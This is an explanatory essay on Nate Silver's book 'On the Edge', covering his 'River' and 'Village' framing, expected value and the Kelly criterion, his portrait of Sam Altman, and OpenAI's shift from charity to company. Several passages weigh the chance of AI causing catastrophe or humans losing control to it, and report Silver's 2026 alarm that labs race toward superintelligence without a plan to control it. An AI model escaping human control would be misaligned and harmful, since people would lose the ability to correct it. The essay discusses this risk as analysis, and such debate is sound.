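# Nate Silver on Sam Altman and OpenAI as Risk-Takers

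## The River, the Village and how Silver thinks about risk

Nate Silver is an American statistician and poker player, best known for forecasting US elections. In August 2024 he published *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*, a book about people who take calculated risks for a living. One of its main characters is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Silver interviewed Altman in 2022 and presents him as a typical member of this group. Silver includes himself in the group too, though by November 2026 he was calling the AI companies' race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "insane". He interprets Altman using a few ideas about risk, most of which he learned from playing poker.

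Poker also led him to politics. In an excerpt from the book's introduction in WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), he recalls working as a consultant by day and playing online at night, until poker paid so much better that he quit the job. He played professionally from 2004 to 2007. Late in 2006, Congress tucked a measure cutting off payments to online poker sites into an unrelated homeland security bill. Weaker players left, and the games became much harder to beat. Silver wanted the politicians responsible to lose their jobs too, so he began following elections, and in 2008 he founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which drew tens of millions of readers. He left Disney in 2023 after about ten years there and now publishes his forecasts in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. In 2024 he also took an advisory job at Polymarket, a site where people bet on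 elections and other events.

*On the Edge* took Silver three years and about 200 interviews. The first half covers poker, casinos and sports betting, and the second covers venture capital, cryptocurrency, AI and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good). The AI chapter is numbered ∞ and titled "Termination". In *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, an interview with Hickey, a journalist who once worked for him, Silver said that AI had been a pretty minor part of the outline. He also named the book's five biggest characters: Elon Musk; the investor Peter Thiel; Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, now serving 25 years for fraud; Altman; and "probably" the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

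### Two rival elites

Silver calls this whole group the River. He first called it a pool, but the people he had in mind were too scattered for that name. They range from professionals grinding out a living in small poker games to billionaires. Silver sorts what they have in common into two clusters. Zvi Mowshowitz, himself a former professional gambler and trader who now writes about AI, quotes both at length in *Book Review*.

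The first cluster describes how people in the River, or Riverians, think. They reason analytically and abstractly, looking for general rules behind particular cases and using those rules to build models. They also "decouple", which means judging a thing apart from its context, as when someone admires a painting but thinks the painter is a bad person. The second cluster describes their temperament. Riverians are intensely competitive, critical, contrarian and tolerant of risk. Silver puts risk tolerance here because people who go against the crowd put their careers at risk, even if they are timid in the rest of life.

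Silver contrasts the River with the Village, the American East Coast establishment, which includes the media, government, much of academia, and institutions such as Harvard and *The New York Times*. He told Hickey that the Village decides by consensus, avoids risk, throws out people who say the wrong thing, and often ends up promoting the interests of the Democratic Party. Both groups are tiny elites. Silver has spent most of his career in the news media, but he writes that "the people in the River are my tribe".

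The 2016 election showed Silver the divide between the River and the Village. His final forecast gave Donald Trump a 29% chance. Prediction markets gave Trump around 17%, according to an investor's *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, and many pundits went lower. When Trump won, people in the Village blamed Silver for getting it wrong, while gamblers thanked him for a profitable tip.

### Expected value, and what it leaves out

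The expected value of a choice is its average result, which you calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Weatherby and Recht (2024), in *The Bookmaker*, a hostile review for the magazine The Point, work through Silver's own case. Suppose that in November 2016 someone offers you a bet that pays you $500 if Trump wins and requires you to pay $100 if he loses. If you believe the *Huffington Post*'s 2% chance of a Trump win, you should expect to lose $88 on average (0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $100). If you believe Silver's 29%, you should expect to make $74. So Silver's forecast was worth money to anyone offered those odds, even though it called Trump the underdog. Weatherby and Recht object that this defends the forecast as a tool for gamblers and has little to do with democracy, which is fair, but the arithmetic is sound.

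Averages can mislead, though. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can make the same bet ten times. The bet pays even money, so a $1 stake wins $1, and it wins 90% of the time. Each dollar staked earns 80 cents on average, so a gambler who cares only about expected value should stake everything every time. The average result after ten bets is about $35,700. But one loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of winning all ten bets is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of ending with nothing. The chance of a loss so large that the player cannot continue is called the risk of ruin. After fifty bets the chance of survival is about half of one percent, yet the average keeps rising because it comes entirely from the few gamblers who win every bet.

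The Kelly criterion is a formula for avoiding this. It gives the share of one's money to stake so that the money grows fastest over many bets:

share to stake = p − (1 − p) / b

Here p is the probability of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. At even odds b is 1, so a gambler with a 90% chance of winning would stake 0.9 − 0.1, or 80%, of their money. A win then multiplies their money by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2, which is severe but leaves some money to bet with.

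| Bets won out of ten | Chance | $100 becomes, staking everything | $100 becomes, staking 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | $102,400 | $35,700 |
| 9 | 39% | $0 | $3,970 |
| 8 | 19% | $0 | $441 |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | $0 | $49 or less |

The Kelly gambler's average is about $14,100, so betting cautiously gives up some 60% of the expected value. In return, the gambler comes out ahead 93% of the time.

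Silver is cautious about the risk of ruin. He told the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that it is rational to maximise expected return as long as the risk of ruin stays very low. By that standard Musk's purchase of Twitter was not especially daring, since he could lose the whole price and remain very rich. Bankman-Fried is the book's example of a man who ignored the risk of ruin, or was even proud of courting it. The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks the book's subtitle gets the lesson backwards. In *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (Gelman, 2024), he points out that Kelly bettors do not risk everything, because they know where the risks are and size their bets accordingly.

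The formula gives the right stake only if the gambler knows the true probability, and an overconfident gambler can lose money even on a good bet. If our gambler believes the chance of winning is 90% but it is really 70%, the formula will give a stake of 80% when the right one is 40%. Staking 80% will shrink the gambler's money by about 7% per bet over the long run. In poker the odds are known and stable, as Jim Lynch, a retired chief actuary, notes in Actuarial Review's *Bros Behaving Badly*, but nobody has such odds for a start-up, let alone for a new technology.

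### Winner's tilt and skin in the game

Silver thinks winning can lead a good gambler to misjudge the odds. Poker players say someone is "on tilt" when emotion makes them play worse than they know how to. They usually mean a loser who is chasing losses or has turned timid, but Silver told 80,000 Hours that winner's tilt can be just as bad. When a few bets pay off, especially bets that everyone else thought foolish, the winner gets both the money and the pleasure of having proved people wrong. Silver compares the effect to a drug cocktail and names Musk and Thiel as men who have felt it.

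A couple of wins prove little about skill. Silver estimates that in a tournament with 10,000 entrants, the best player in the world might win one time in 1,000. That is ten times the average player's chance, but whoever wins still owes most of the victory to luck. A founder with two big successes has even less evidence of his own skill, and more admirers telling him that those successes prove it.

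People with skin in the game bear the losses from their decisions as well as the gains, which ought to help correct their mistakes. Poker players who fool themselves find out by losing money. Silver thinks effective altruists are sincere and clever but get less of this feedback, so they learn less about the limits of their models and trust people too easily. He made the same point to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), adding that poker players have met many brilliant young men on winning streaks who turned out to be bluffing.

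Silicon Valley founders stake ten years on an idea that will probably fail, but Silver doubts that the venture capitalists who fund them take much risk. These investors spread their money over 15 or 20 such bets a year, and Silver, who saw private data from Andreessen's firm, told Hickey that the firm has good years and great years but never a bad one.

### Is the River a real group?

If venture capitalists hardly take risks, it is not obvious why they belong in the same group as a poker professional who can go broke in a bad month. Weatherby and Recht press this objection hardest, arguing that the people who reliably win in a world of gambling are the casino owners and bookmakers, who do not gamble. Slot machines guarantee the house a profit by impoverishing the people who play them. In their view, Silver has made heroes of the gamblers and missed that the River is the casino. They add that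 he became a bookie himself when he joined Polymarket.

Lynch approaches the subject from the perspective of insurance. Good poker players, he says, are risk managers who bet big when the odds are good and little when they are poor, as insurers have done for centuries. He calls Bankman-Fried and people like him risk takers, who harp on expected value and ignore the probability of ruin. Silver draws this distinction too, but he uses one name for both groups. Lynch also tests the book's list of thirteen habits of successful risk-takers by replacing the risk-takers with actors ("Successful actors are prepared"), and the advice reads just as well. The habits may simply be those of successful people, or of anyone interviewed after succeeding. Silver conceded to Hickey that it was fair to want more from the losers.

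Other reviewers criticised how Silver divides people between the River and the Village. Greg Fournier, in National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter*, finds the River "somewhat amorphous" but recognisable, and asks where the Republicans are. Those who passed the 2006 gambling law belong to neither camp. Gelman proposes a third place for them, the Fort, which is as cautious as the Village but on the right. These gaps weaken Silver's theory of American politics more than his portrait of anyone in technology. The main problem with that portrait is that he groups unlike people together in the River.

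Silver's best evidence that the River exists is its members' shared vocabulary. He told The Information that while writing the book he kept meeting the same analytic type, including Thiel and Altman, who talked in terms of expected value, game theory and Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in). Some people also move between these worlds, such as the former poker players he knows who became effective altruists and then investment managers. When Cowen objected that these were very different groups, Silver acknowledged that effective altruists were unusual in being analytical without being very competitive. The River therefore seems a reasonable name for a shared culture, but it is a poor guide to how any one member will behave, because people who talk fluently about expected value may still differ in whether they size their bets carefully or risk everything.

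Silver told Hickey that his portrait of Thiel is not particularly flattering, and complained that some reviewers miss this because he does not call Thiel a bad person in every other sentence. He said that some of his subjects are "difficult assholes", that a lot of the industries are quite predatory, and that success has gone to the River's head. He thinks the two elites' criticisms of each other are mostly true: the Village is often too averse to risk and lets politics interfere with its expertise, and the River is hypocritical and strays far outside what it knows.

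This answers the charge that Silver is a cheerleader. It does less to answer a milder complaint from Mowshowitz, who shares Silver's outlook and found no mistakes in the gambling chapters. Mowshowitz thinks Silver believed too much of the story that Silicon Valley insiders tell visitors, and essentially took Altman's word on the history of OpenAI.

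## Silver's case that Altman is a typical River risk-taker

Silver interviewed Altman in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and thinks the timing was lucky. He told 80,000 Hours that people at OpenAI already knew how quickly their models were improving, while few outsiders did. Altman had a "very cool secret" and was not yet famous enough to be careful about everything he said.

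In Silver's retelling, Altman accepts that AI could do catastrophic damage to civilisation if its goals turn out not to match ours. But he expects AI to end global poverty and help people live longer, so he thinks the risk is worth taking. Silver was paraphrasing two years later, so the exact wording may not be Altman's. The form of the argument struck Silver. Most chief executives play down the dangers of what they sell, but Altman reasoned as Riverians do, including the worst outcome in his calculation and still concluding that the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

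Altman was less patient with people who weigh the same risks and reach a different conclusion. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, quotes him telling Silver that the naysayers are "people who want to be pessimistic because it makes them cool". That may explain why some people voice their fears, but it has no bearing on whether the fears are justified, and Altman had just granted that they might be. Silver is not a doomer, but he writes in the book that dismissing the concerns is "ignorant".

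In a footnote to the AI chapter, Silver writes that Altman found self-improving AI, meaning AI trained to build better AI, "really scary" and said that OpenAI was not pursuing it. A contributor to the forum LessWrong had thought automated AI research was part of OpenAI's plan, and suspects in *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* that Silver and Altman misunderstood each other. A reply to the post suggests that Altman may have meant to rule out only a loop that runs without people, since in 2015 he had proposed that self-improving software should need a human to approve each round of improvement. If so, the footnote makes OpenAI's plans sound more cautious than they were.

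Silver also traces the River's temperament to childhood. He told Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, that extreme risk-takers often had childhoods hard enough to leave them with a chip on the shoulder, but enough privilege to get several chances. His examples are Musk and Jeff Bezos. By contrast, Altman, who used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes founders in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* as mostly upper-middle class, reasonably smart and raised by loving parents. Silver may be thinking of the most spectacular winners and Altman of everyone who applies for funding. Either way, Silver's case that Altman is a Riverian rests mainly on how Altman reasons.

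### The arithmetic of the bet

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how large it is and how much good AI would do. Suppose AI has a probability p of destroying everything people now have, and otherwise makes the world better by a fraction g. The bet breaks even when the average gain equals the average loss:

(1 − p) × g = p, which gives g = p / (1 − p)

If p is 10%, then g is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about the average should accept a 10% chance of dying today in return for a 90% chance of living slightly more than 4.4 extra years, though many people would refuse.

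Silver puts p(doom), the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, at 2% to 20%. He told Carroll that the range is wide partly because people mean different things by doom. He thinks AI is pretty unlikely to destroy all life, but finds it "dangerously plausible" that people will lose control of their lives to it. The range is also wide because the experts he talked to over three years could not agree, and he did not want to put his own view above theirs. Carroll puts the chance at one in a thousand or less because he thinks the higher estimates are extrapolated from very little data.

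| Chance of losing everything | Where the figure comes from | Gain needed to break even | Extra life needed by someone with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Carroll's upper estimate | 0.1% | 2 weeks |
| 2% | Bottom of Silver's range | 2% | 10 months |
| 10% | A 90/10 coin flip | 11% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | Top of Silver's range | 25% | 10 years |
| 50% | A fair coin flip | 100% | 40 years |

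These thresholds are low compared with what Altman promises. An end to poverty and much longer lives would improve the world by more than a quarter by most measures, so anyone who believes in those benefits and judges bets by their expected value should take this one even at a 20% risk. But the same reasoning would justify almost any gamble with a big enough promised prize.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

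As Silver told Carroll, expected value works best for people who make the same kind of bet many times. A poker player sees thousands of hands and a venture capitalist may back 500 companies, so their luck roughly evens out. For one-off choices, such as a divorce or an irreversible medical procedure, he thinks people can reasonably differ in how much risk they accept. Building superintelligence is a one-off choice for everybody. Investors in a failed start-up still have the rest of their fund, but humanity has no other civilisation to fall back on. Someone could therefore accept all of Altman's premises and still reasonably refuse the bet.

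The bet also fails the Kelly criterion, at any odds, because the criterion rules out staking everything when there is some chance of losing. That is probably too strict for a whole society, since it would also forbid a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Silver's own rule allows a very low risk of ruin. But even a 2% risk of human extinction is hard to call very low, and a 20% risk plainly isn't.

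Silver does not conclude that AI development should stop. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would be selfish for people in rich countries to block it for decades while much of the world is poor. He was more open to shorter pauses, which change the calculation a good deal. The comparison so far has been between building AI and never building it, but a company can also build it later or more carefully. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, asked how long a delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk of ruin from 20% to 15%. If a good outcome is worth 100 and ruin is worth zero, going ahead now is worth 80 on average, and waiting is worth 85 minus the value lost to the delay. Waiting is better if the delay loses less than 5, and if the good outcome would last for centuries, a wait of a few years should lose far less than that.

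Altman could answer that waiting does no good if a rival goes ahead anyway. Carroll suggested that Altman wants to be first because he trusts himself to control AI better than others would. Silver replied that this can be a "self-serving rationale" and compared the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. The dilemma is real, but a large player has less of an excuse than a small one. Silver thinks the decisions of someone like Altman matter more than they would in an open market because only a few companies are in the race. He also thinks the engineers have a lot of power because they could leave.

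The calculation also treats humanity as a single gambler, when a few people are placing the bet for everyone else. Silver compared this with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He said some of the physicists feared there was perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. He thinks the risk was justifiable in the middle of a world war, and the decision at least belonged to a government with some claim to act for its people. He asked Carroll what gives a private individual the right to take such a bet at 50/50, "or even for 90/10 odds". His own estimates of the risk from AI range from 20 to 200 times the risk that worried the physicists.

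Altman has acknowledged this objection. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a 2023 magazine profile, quotes his 2016 remark to The New Yorker that if he were not involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Silver told 80,000 Hours about a possible remedy suggested by the entrepreneur Emmett Shear, which is to pick ordinary citizens at random, as for a jury, and have them deliberate.

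### The two Sams

Silver's book discusses Altman alongside Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed in late 2022 just as Altman's company "was soaring to new heights". Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver’s risky business* quotes that line, along with Silver's remark that Bankman-Fried was more than a citizen of the River and "might have been the president of it". In the reviewer's words, Altman, for Silver, "embodies the best traits of the River", which is warmer than anything Silver said about Altman to Wiblin or Carroll. Bankless' *Nate Silver Talks Crypto & AI Risks, Trump's Chances* summarizes another Silver interview more coolly, saying that Altman takes risks too but "appears more responsible".

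It takes little caution to be more careful than Bankman-Fried. He told Cowen that he would flip a coin with an even chance of destroying the world if the other side made the world slightly more than twice as good, and that he would keep flipping. Silver explained the problem with repeating such bets to Carroll, using a coin that doubles your money 51% of the time and otherwise takes all of it. After ten flips, the average result is 22% more than you started with, but you have only about one chance in 840 of having anything left. Wiblin had always assumed that Bankman-Fried was talking like a philosophy student and did not mean it. Silver disagreed because he had spoken to Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy, and the answer hardly changed. Silver said on Conversations with Tyler that Bankman-Fried thought anyone unwilling to risk ending up a laughingstock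 was doing something wrong.

Silver does not think Altman would flip the coin at 50/50, but one of Silver's sources thought he might at 90/10. This is thin evidence, since it is someone else's guess about what Altman would do in a thought experiment. If the guess is right, Altman would make the same kind of bet as Bankman-Fried, but only at much better odds. The risk also compounds if the bet is repeated. A company that took a 90/10 gamble with each of five generations of models would have a 59% chance of getting through all five.

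Silver also thinks the two men wanted different things. Bankman-Fried treated his second $100 billion as just as valuable as his first, because he claimed he would give it all away or had plans as grand as buying the presidency. Someone who thinks like that has no reason to stop doubling his bets. Altman will live comfortably whatever happens to OpenAI, so Silver thinks more money can add little to his happiness. But wealth does not obviously weaken the motives that Silver says matter more to Riverians, which are winning and proving people wrong. He says they use money mostly to keep score.

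Silver also argues that Altman is not a strict utilitarian, someone who counts every person's welfare equally. He recalled Altman saying, he thought in The New Yorker, that he valued his family and friends far more than strangers and would kill ten strangers to defend his family, "or something". This made Silver trust him more. He was probably thinking of Tad Friend's 2016 profile, which Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, called remarkable. Silver was speaking from memory and was sure of neither the source nor the wording, so the number is unreliable. His reason for trusting Altman more is also doubtful. Loving your family more than strangers might keep you from a gamble that could kill your family, but it gives strangers less protection, and nearly everyone at risk in Altman's bet is a stranger to him.

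### Openness and shared gains

Wiblin proposed two structural differences between Altman and Bankman-Fried, since he thought better judgement alone would not be much of one. One is openness. Bankman-Fried's customers believed their deposits were safe, so they could not object to a gamble they knew nothing about, whereas Altman has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so anyone who dislikes the risk can press for regulation. Silver agreed. He thinks critics who see Altman's warnings as a sales pitch misunderstand people in technology, who mostly say what they believe.

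But a warning is useful only to people who can act on it, and Wiblin pointed out how few can. Voters in the United States have some influence, as do a handful of Chinese officials and perhaps some British voters. People in Nigeria may have a quite different taste for risk, but they can do almost nothing about the risks being taken. They are better informed than FTX's customers were, but they have even less chance to opt out, since those customers chose to open an account.

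The other difference is who gains if the bet succeeds. FTX's depositors bore the losses on bets whose profits went to Bankman-Fried. Wiblin argued that if AI goes well, nearly everyone benefits, and the poor have the most to gain because their lives have the most room to improve. This is a strong point in Altman's favour, and it suggests that some people with no say in the bet might want it to go ahead.

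But Silver worries that the benefits may not reach them. He described to Wiblin a future of "hyper-commodified casino capitalism", in which companies use AI to work out the most each customer would pay for everything and then charge it. In a darker version, the AIs and a few chief executives make 90% of the world's decisions. Whether someone should accept the bet also depends on their share of the gains. At a 10% risk of losing everything, the bet is worth taking on average for someone whose life would become 20% better, but not for someone whose life would become 5% better. Wiblin accepts that Altman stands to gain far more than most people, in fame as well as money. Altman could therefore calculate honestly and still choose a gamble that is bad for many of the people he is making it for.

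### Trolling and trust

Altman likes to provoke, which makes it harder to work out how much risk he would really take. In early 2024 he was reportedly seeking $7 trillion for a venture to make AI chips, about a quarter of annual US GDP. Silver told Confino that the figure was "another kind of trollish statement" and that Altman belongs in the "troll camp". He meant this fairly kindly. He enjoys Altman's social media posts, which he finds funny and unlike a chief executive's. He told Wiblin that Altman is sometimes too candid for the head of such a large company, and he trusts Altman more for it.

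Silver seems unsure, however, whether Altman was being candid, saying what he thought even when it hurt him, or trolling for a reaction. He treated the $7 trillion as a provocation when speaking to Confino, but with Wiblin he brought it up as a sign of how much computing power further progress might need. Silver could compare answers from five or six conversations when deciding whether Bankman-Fried meant his wild remarks, but his account of Altman's reasoning comes mostly from one conversation in 2022.

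### Altman on acceptable risk in 2026

Altman has since described more precisely which risks he would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports an October 2026 interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give those up for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he would not accept the gravest dangers, including people seriously losing control to AI. He also rejected the idea that a single lab should hold the technology for safety's sake and share the gains.

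This is a better way to think about risk than the argument Silver heard in 2022. The world can recover from scams and most hacks, so it makes sense to weigh them against the benefits. A loss of control might be permanent, and Altman now treats it separately instead of weighing it with the other risks. But he has not said how small the chance of it must be. Anyone who builds more powerful AI accepts some chance of losing control, so treating that risk separately doesn't help much until someone gives a figure.

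In November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That preference is compatible with taking the 90/10 flip, since a gambler also prefers keeping his money to losing it, and he bets because he expects to win. They also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. The proposal is better evidence of Altman's attitude to risk, because a company that stopped at such a limit would give up some expected value to lower the risk of ruin, as a Kelly bettor does.

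## OpenAI's founding bet and its commercial turn

OpenAI's founders intended it to be able to turn down money for the sake of safety. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in a lawsuit between the two men. In December 2015 Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Backers including Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business pledged $1 billion.

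OpenAI's founders bet that neural networks would keep improving as they got bigger, that a charity could lead the field safely, and, from 2019, that investors' money would not change OpenAI's purpose. Only the first of these three bets has clearly succeeded. Silver follows Altman's version of this history fairly closely, as Mowshowitz complained, and that version makes it easy to see the three as a single successful long shot.

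### Bigger networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a great many numbers, known as parameters. In 2015 plenty of researchers doubted that larger networks would lead to anything like general intelligence. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, found that the improvement followed a simple rule:

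error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much (2^20). The rule held very steadily, which was encouraging, but it also meant that each further improvement would cost OpenAI far more than the last. Luckily, small cuts in the error brought large gains in what the models could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about two months later it had an estimated 100 million users.

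Founding OpenAI was a very good bet for the people who made it. If it had failed, the donors would have lost some money and the researchers a few years. Its success made staff and investors rich and gave the public a useful tool. But success also exposed everyone else to the dangers Altman had described to Silver, since an AI that doesn't work is unlikely to escape human control.

### A charity in the lead

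OpenAI said in its 2015 announcement that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The public had the most to gain from these promises, and the most to lose if OpenAI broke them after people had come to rely on them.

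The charity soon ran short of money. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about 14% of the $1 billion pledged. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he warned his former colleagues by email that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI says Musk himself favoured a for-profit company in 2017, provided he ran it and held most of the shares.

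So a charity living on donations could not lead the field for long. The nonprofit board also had trouble controlling a rich company. It dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. The founders had worried about one company winning the AI race, but OpenAI's example did not keep others from entering it. Some of its senior researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

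### Investors' money

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

The cap gave the public an unusual claim on OpenAI's profits. Suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and were paid first. The charity would get nothing until the investors had made $1 trillion, then all the profits after that. It would gain little from a merely successful company but would own most of the wealth from an AI that transformed the economy.

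OpenAI gave up this arrangement on 28 October 2025. It turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders, and replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The example above shows what the charity gained and lost:

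| Total value to share out | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better with shares until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and much worse above that. It also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores some of the lost claim. It still appoints the company's directors. A $122 billion funding round that closed in March 2026 has since diluted the 2025 holdings.

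Altman argues that the benefits of AI justify its risks. The restructuring bears on that argument because it lets investors keep more of the profits, which reduces the public's share if the benefits turn out to be huge. People could still gain from cheaper medicine or better tools without owning any of OpenAI.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business that enriched its insiders. He sought as much as $134 billion. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The ruling protected OpenAI's new structure but did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise.

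A company can also change its aims without anyone deciding to, because some goals are easier to measure than others. Silver told 80,000 Hours that during the pandemic, news channels showed a running count of Covid cases, but nobody kept a similar count of loneliness or lost schooling, so people gave those harms too little weight. OpenAI can count its users and revenue every day, but it has no similar measure of how much closer its products have brought a loss of control over AI.

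### Is Altman a founder or an investor?

Silver complains that venture capitalists talk like gamblers while the founders they back take most of the risk. If one start-up in twenty becomes a great success, a founder who spends ten years on one company has a 95% chance of missing out. An investor who backs twenty companies a year has a 36% chance of backing no great success in a given year (0.95^20), but only about a one in 28,500 chance of backing none among 200 companies over ten years. Start-ups tend to fail together in a slump, so the investor's risk is higher than this, but still far lower than the founder's.

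Altman has been both a founder and an investor. He founded a start-up at 19, and by 2015 he was running Y Combinator, which backed hundreds of start-ups, and had his own portfolio. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, although he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund, and he received no shares in the 2025 restructuring. His wealth comes from other companies. He invested $375 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021, and was one of Reddit's largest shareholders when it licensed its data to OpenAI in 2024.

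Financially, then, Altman resembles the investor. If OpenAI went bankrupt, he would lose his job and much of his reputation, but he would still be very rich. Having no shares removes one motive for recklessness, but it also means he has less to lose than a founder with everything invested in one company.

OpenAI is much more exposed. In November 2025 Altman said it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. At the time, it was on course for about $20 billion in annual revenue. The commitment equals about 70 years of revenue at that rate, so the company has to grow enormously or renegotiate. Its investors can diversify, but its employees mostly can't, and its suppliers are building data centres because of its orders.

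### The case for selling AI

Altman's best argument for the commercial turn is cost. At the planned rate of spending, all the donations OpenAI says it received would pay for about seven hours of computing. A laboratory that refused investors' money could have published good safety papers, but it would have been studying other people's models. Silver has some sympathy with this view of institutions. About a year after his book came out, he said in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power* that power was moving from universities to companies partly because companies have a reason to answer questions quickly, though he thought the world needed both.

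Altman also argues that releasing AI makes it safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023, he wrote that society and AI need to adapt to each other gradually, and that people can't learn enough about a powerful system by studying it in a laboratory. He preferred to start early and improve slowly. He thought that if developers waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, a later breakthrough could use all of them at once, and progress would be much more sudden. This is a serious argument for releasing ChatGPT, but it is hard to reconcile with the $7 trillion chip venture, because having far more chips could also make progress more sudden.

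Karen Hao, a journalist who profiled OpenAI in 2020, argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that costs did not force OpenAI to become commercial, because it chose the expensive method. In her account, once OpenAI had decided to win by building the biggest models, it needed Microsoft's money, and then it needed products and secrecy to keep the money coming. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour while promising progress. Her examples include Kenyan workers who read disturbing text for under $2 an hour to help make OpenAI's models safer, and communities in Chile and Uruguay that opposed data centres over their water use. She favours smaller systems for particular jobs, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

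Hao is right that OpenAI needed billions of dollars because of a choice it made. Her alternative is less convincing as a way for OpenAI to have led the field, since the bet on size worked and someone else would probably have made it. But OpenAI was only supposed to lead as a means to safety. Releasing ChatGPT taught it a great deal about how people use and misuse AI, but also alarmed Google into speeding up its own products. OpenAI's strategy of learning gradually works badly if each release pushes competitors to move faster and so leaves less time to learn.

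### Silver changes his tone

In 2024, Silver called a decades-long block on AI selfish but was open to shorter pauses. He expected progress to hit plateaus and thought a fast takeoff, in which AI far surpasses human ability within months, was less likely than a slow one.

A year later he was, if anything, calmer about AI. In a July 2025 interview with Cowen, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025), he put AI's progress over the past year at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected, slightly slower than his middle guess. He stood by his forecast that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. Cowen expected it to take one to two years and called him much too pessimistic. On ChinaTalk, Silver gave a 25% chance that AI would "blow our socks off" fairly soon and another 25% that it would do so over the following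 decades. In the remaining half of cases, he thought AI would matter more than the internet or the car without fundamentally changing how people live together.

Cowen was right about the forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised ones. Silver had been wrong by about a decade in the field he knows best. That error gives him good reason to take fast progress more seriously, whether or not it is what changed his mind.

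On 24 November 2026, Silver published "AI is moving way too fast" in his newsletter. In the passage he chose to promote it, Silver (2026) calls the situation "increasingly unhinged". He finds it "insane" that the leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are competing to build "recursive superintelligence" without "a confident plan to control it", and he thinks they are even further from knowing how to make it serve humanity as a whole. Although he objects to the pace in his title, his argument would lose much of its force if the labs had a plan that deserved confidence, which they could in principle develop.

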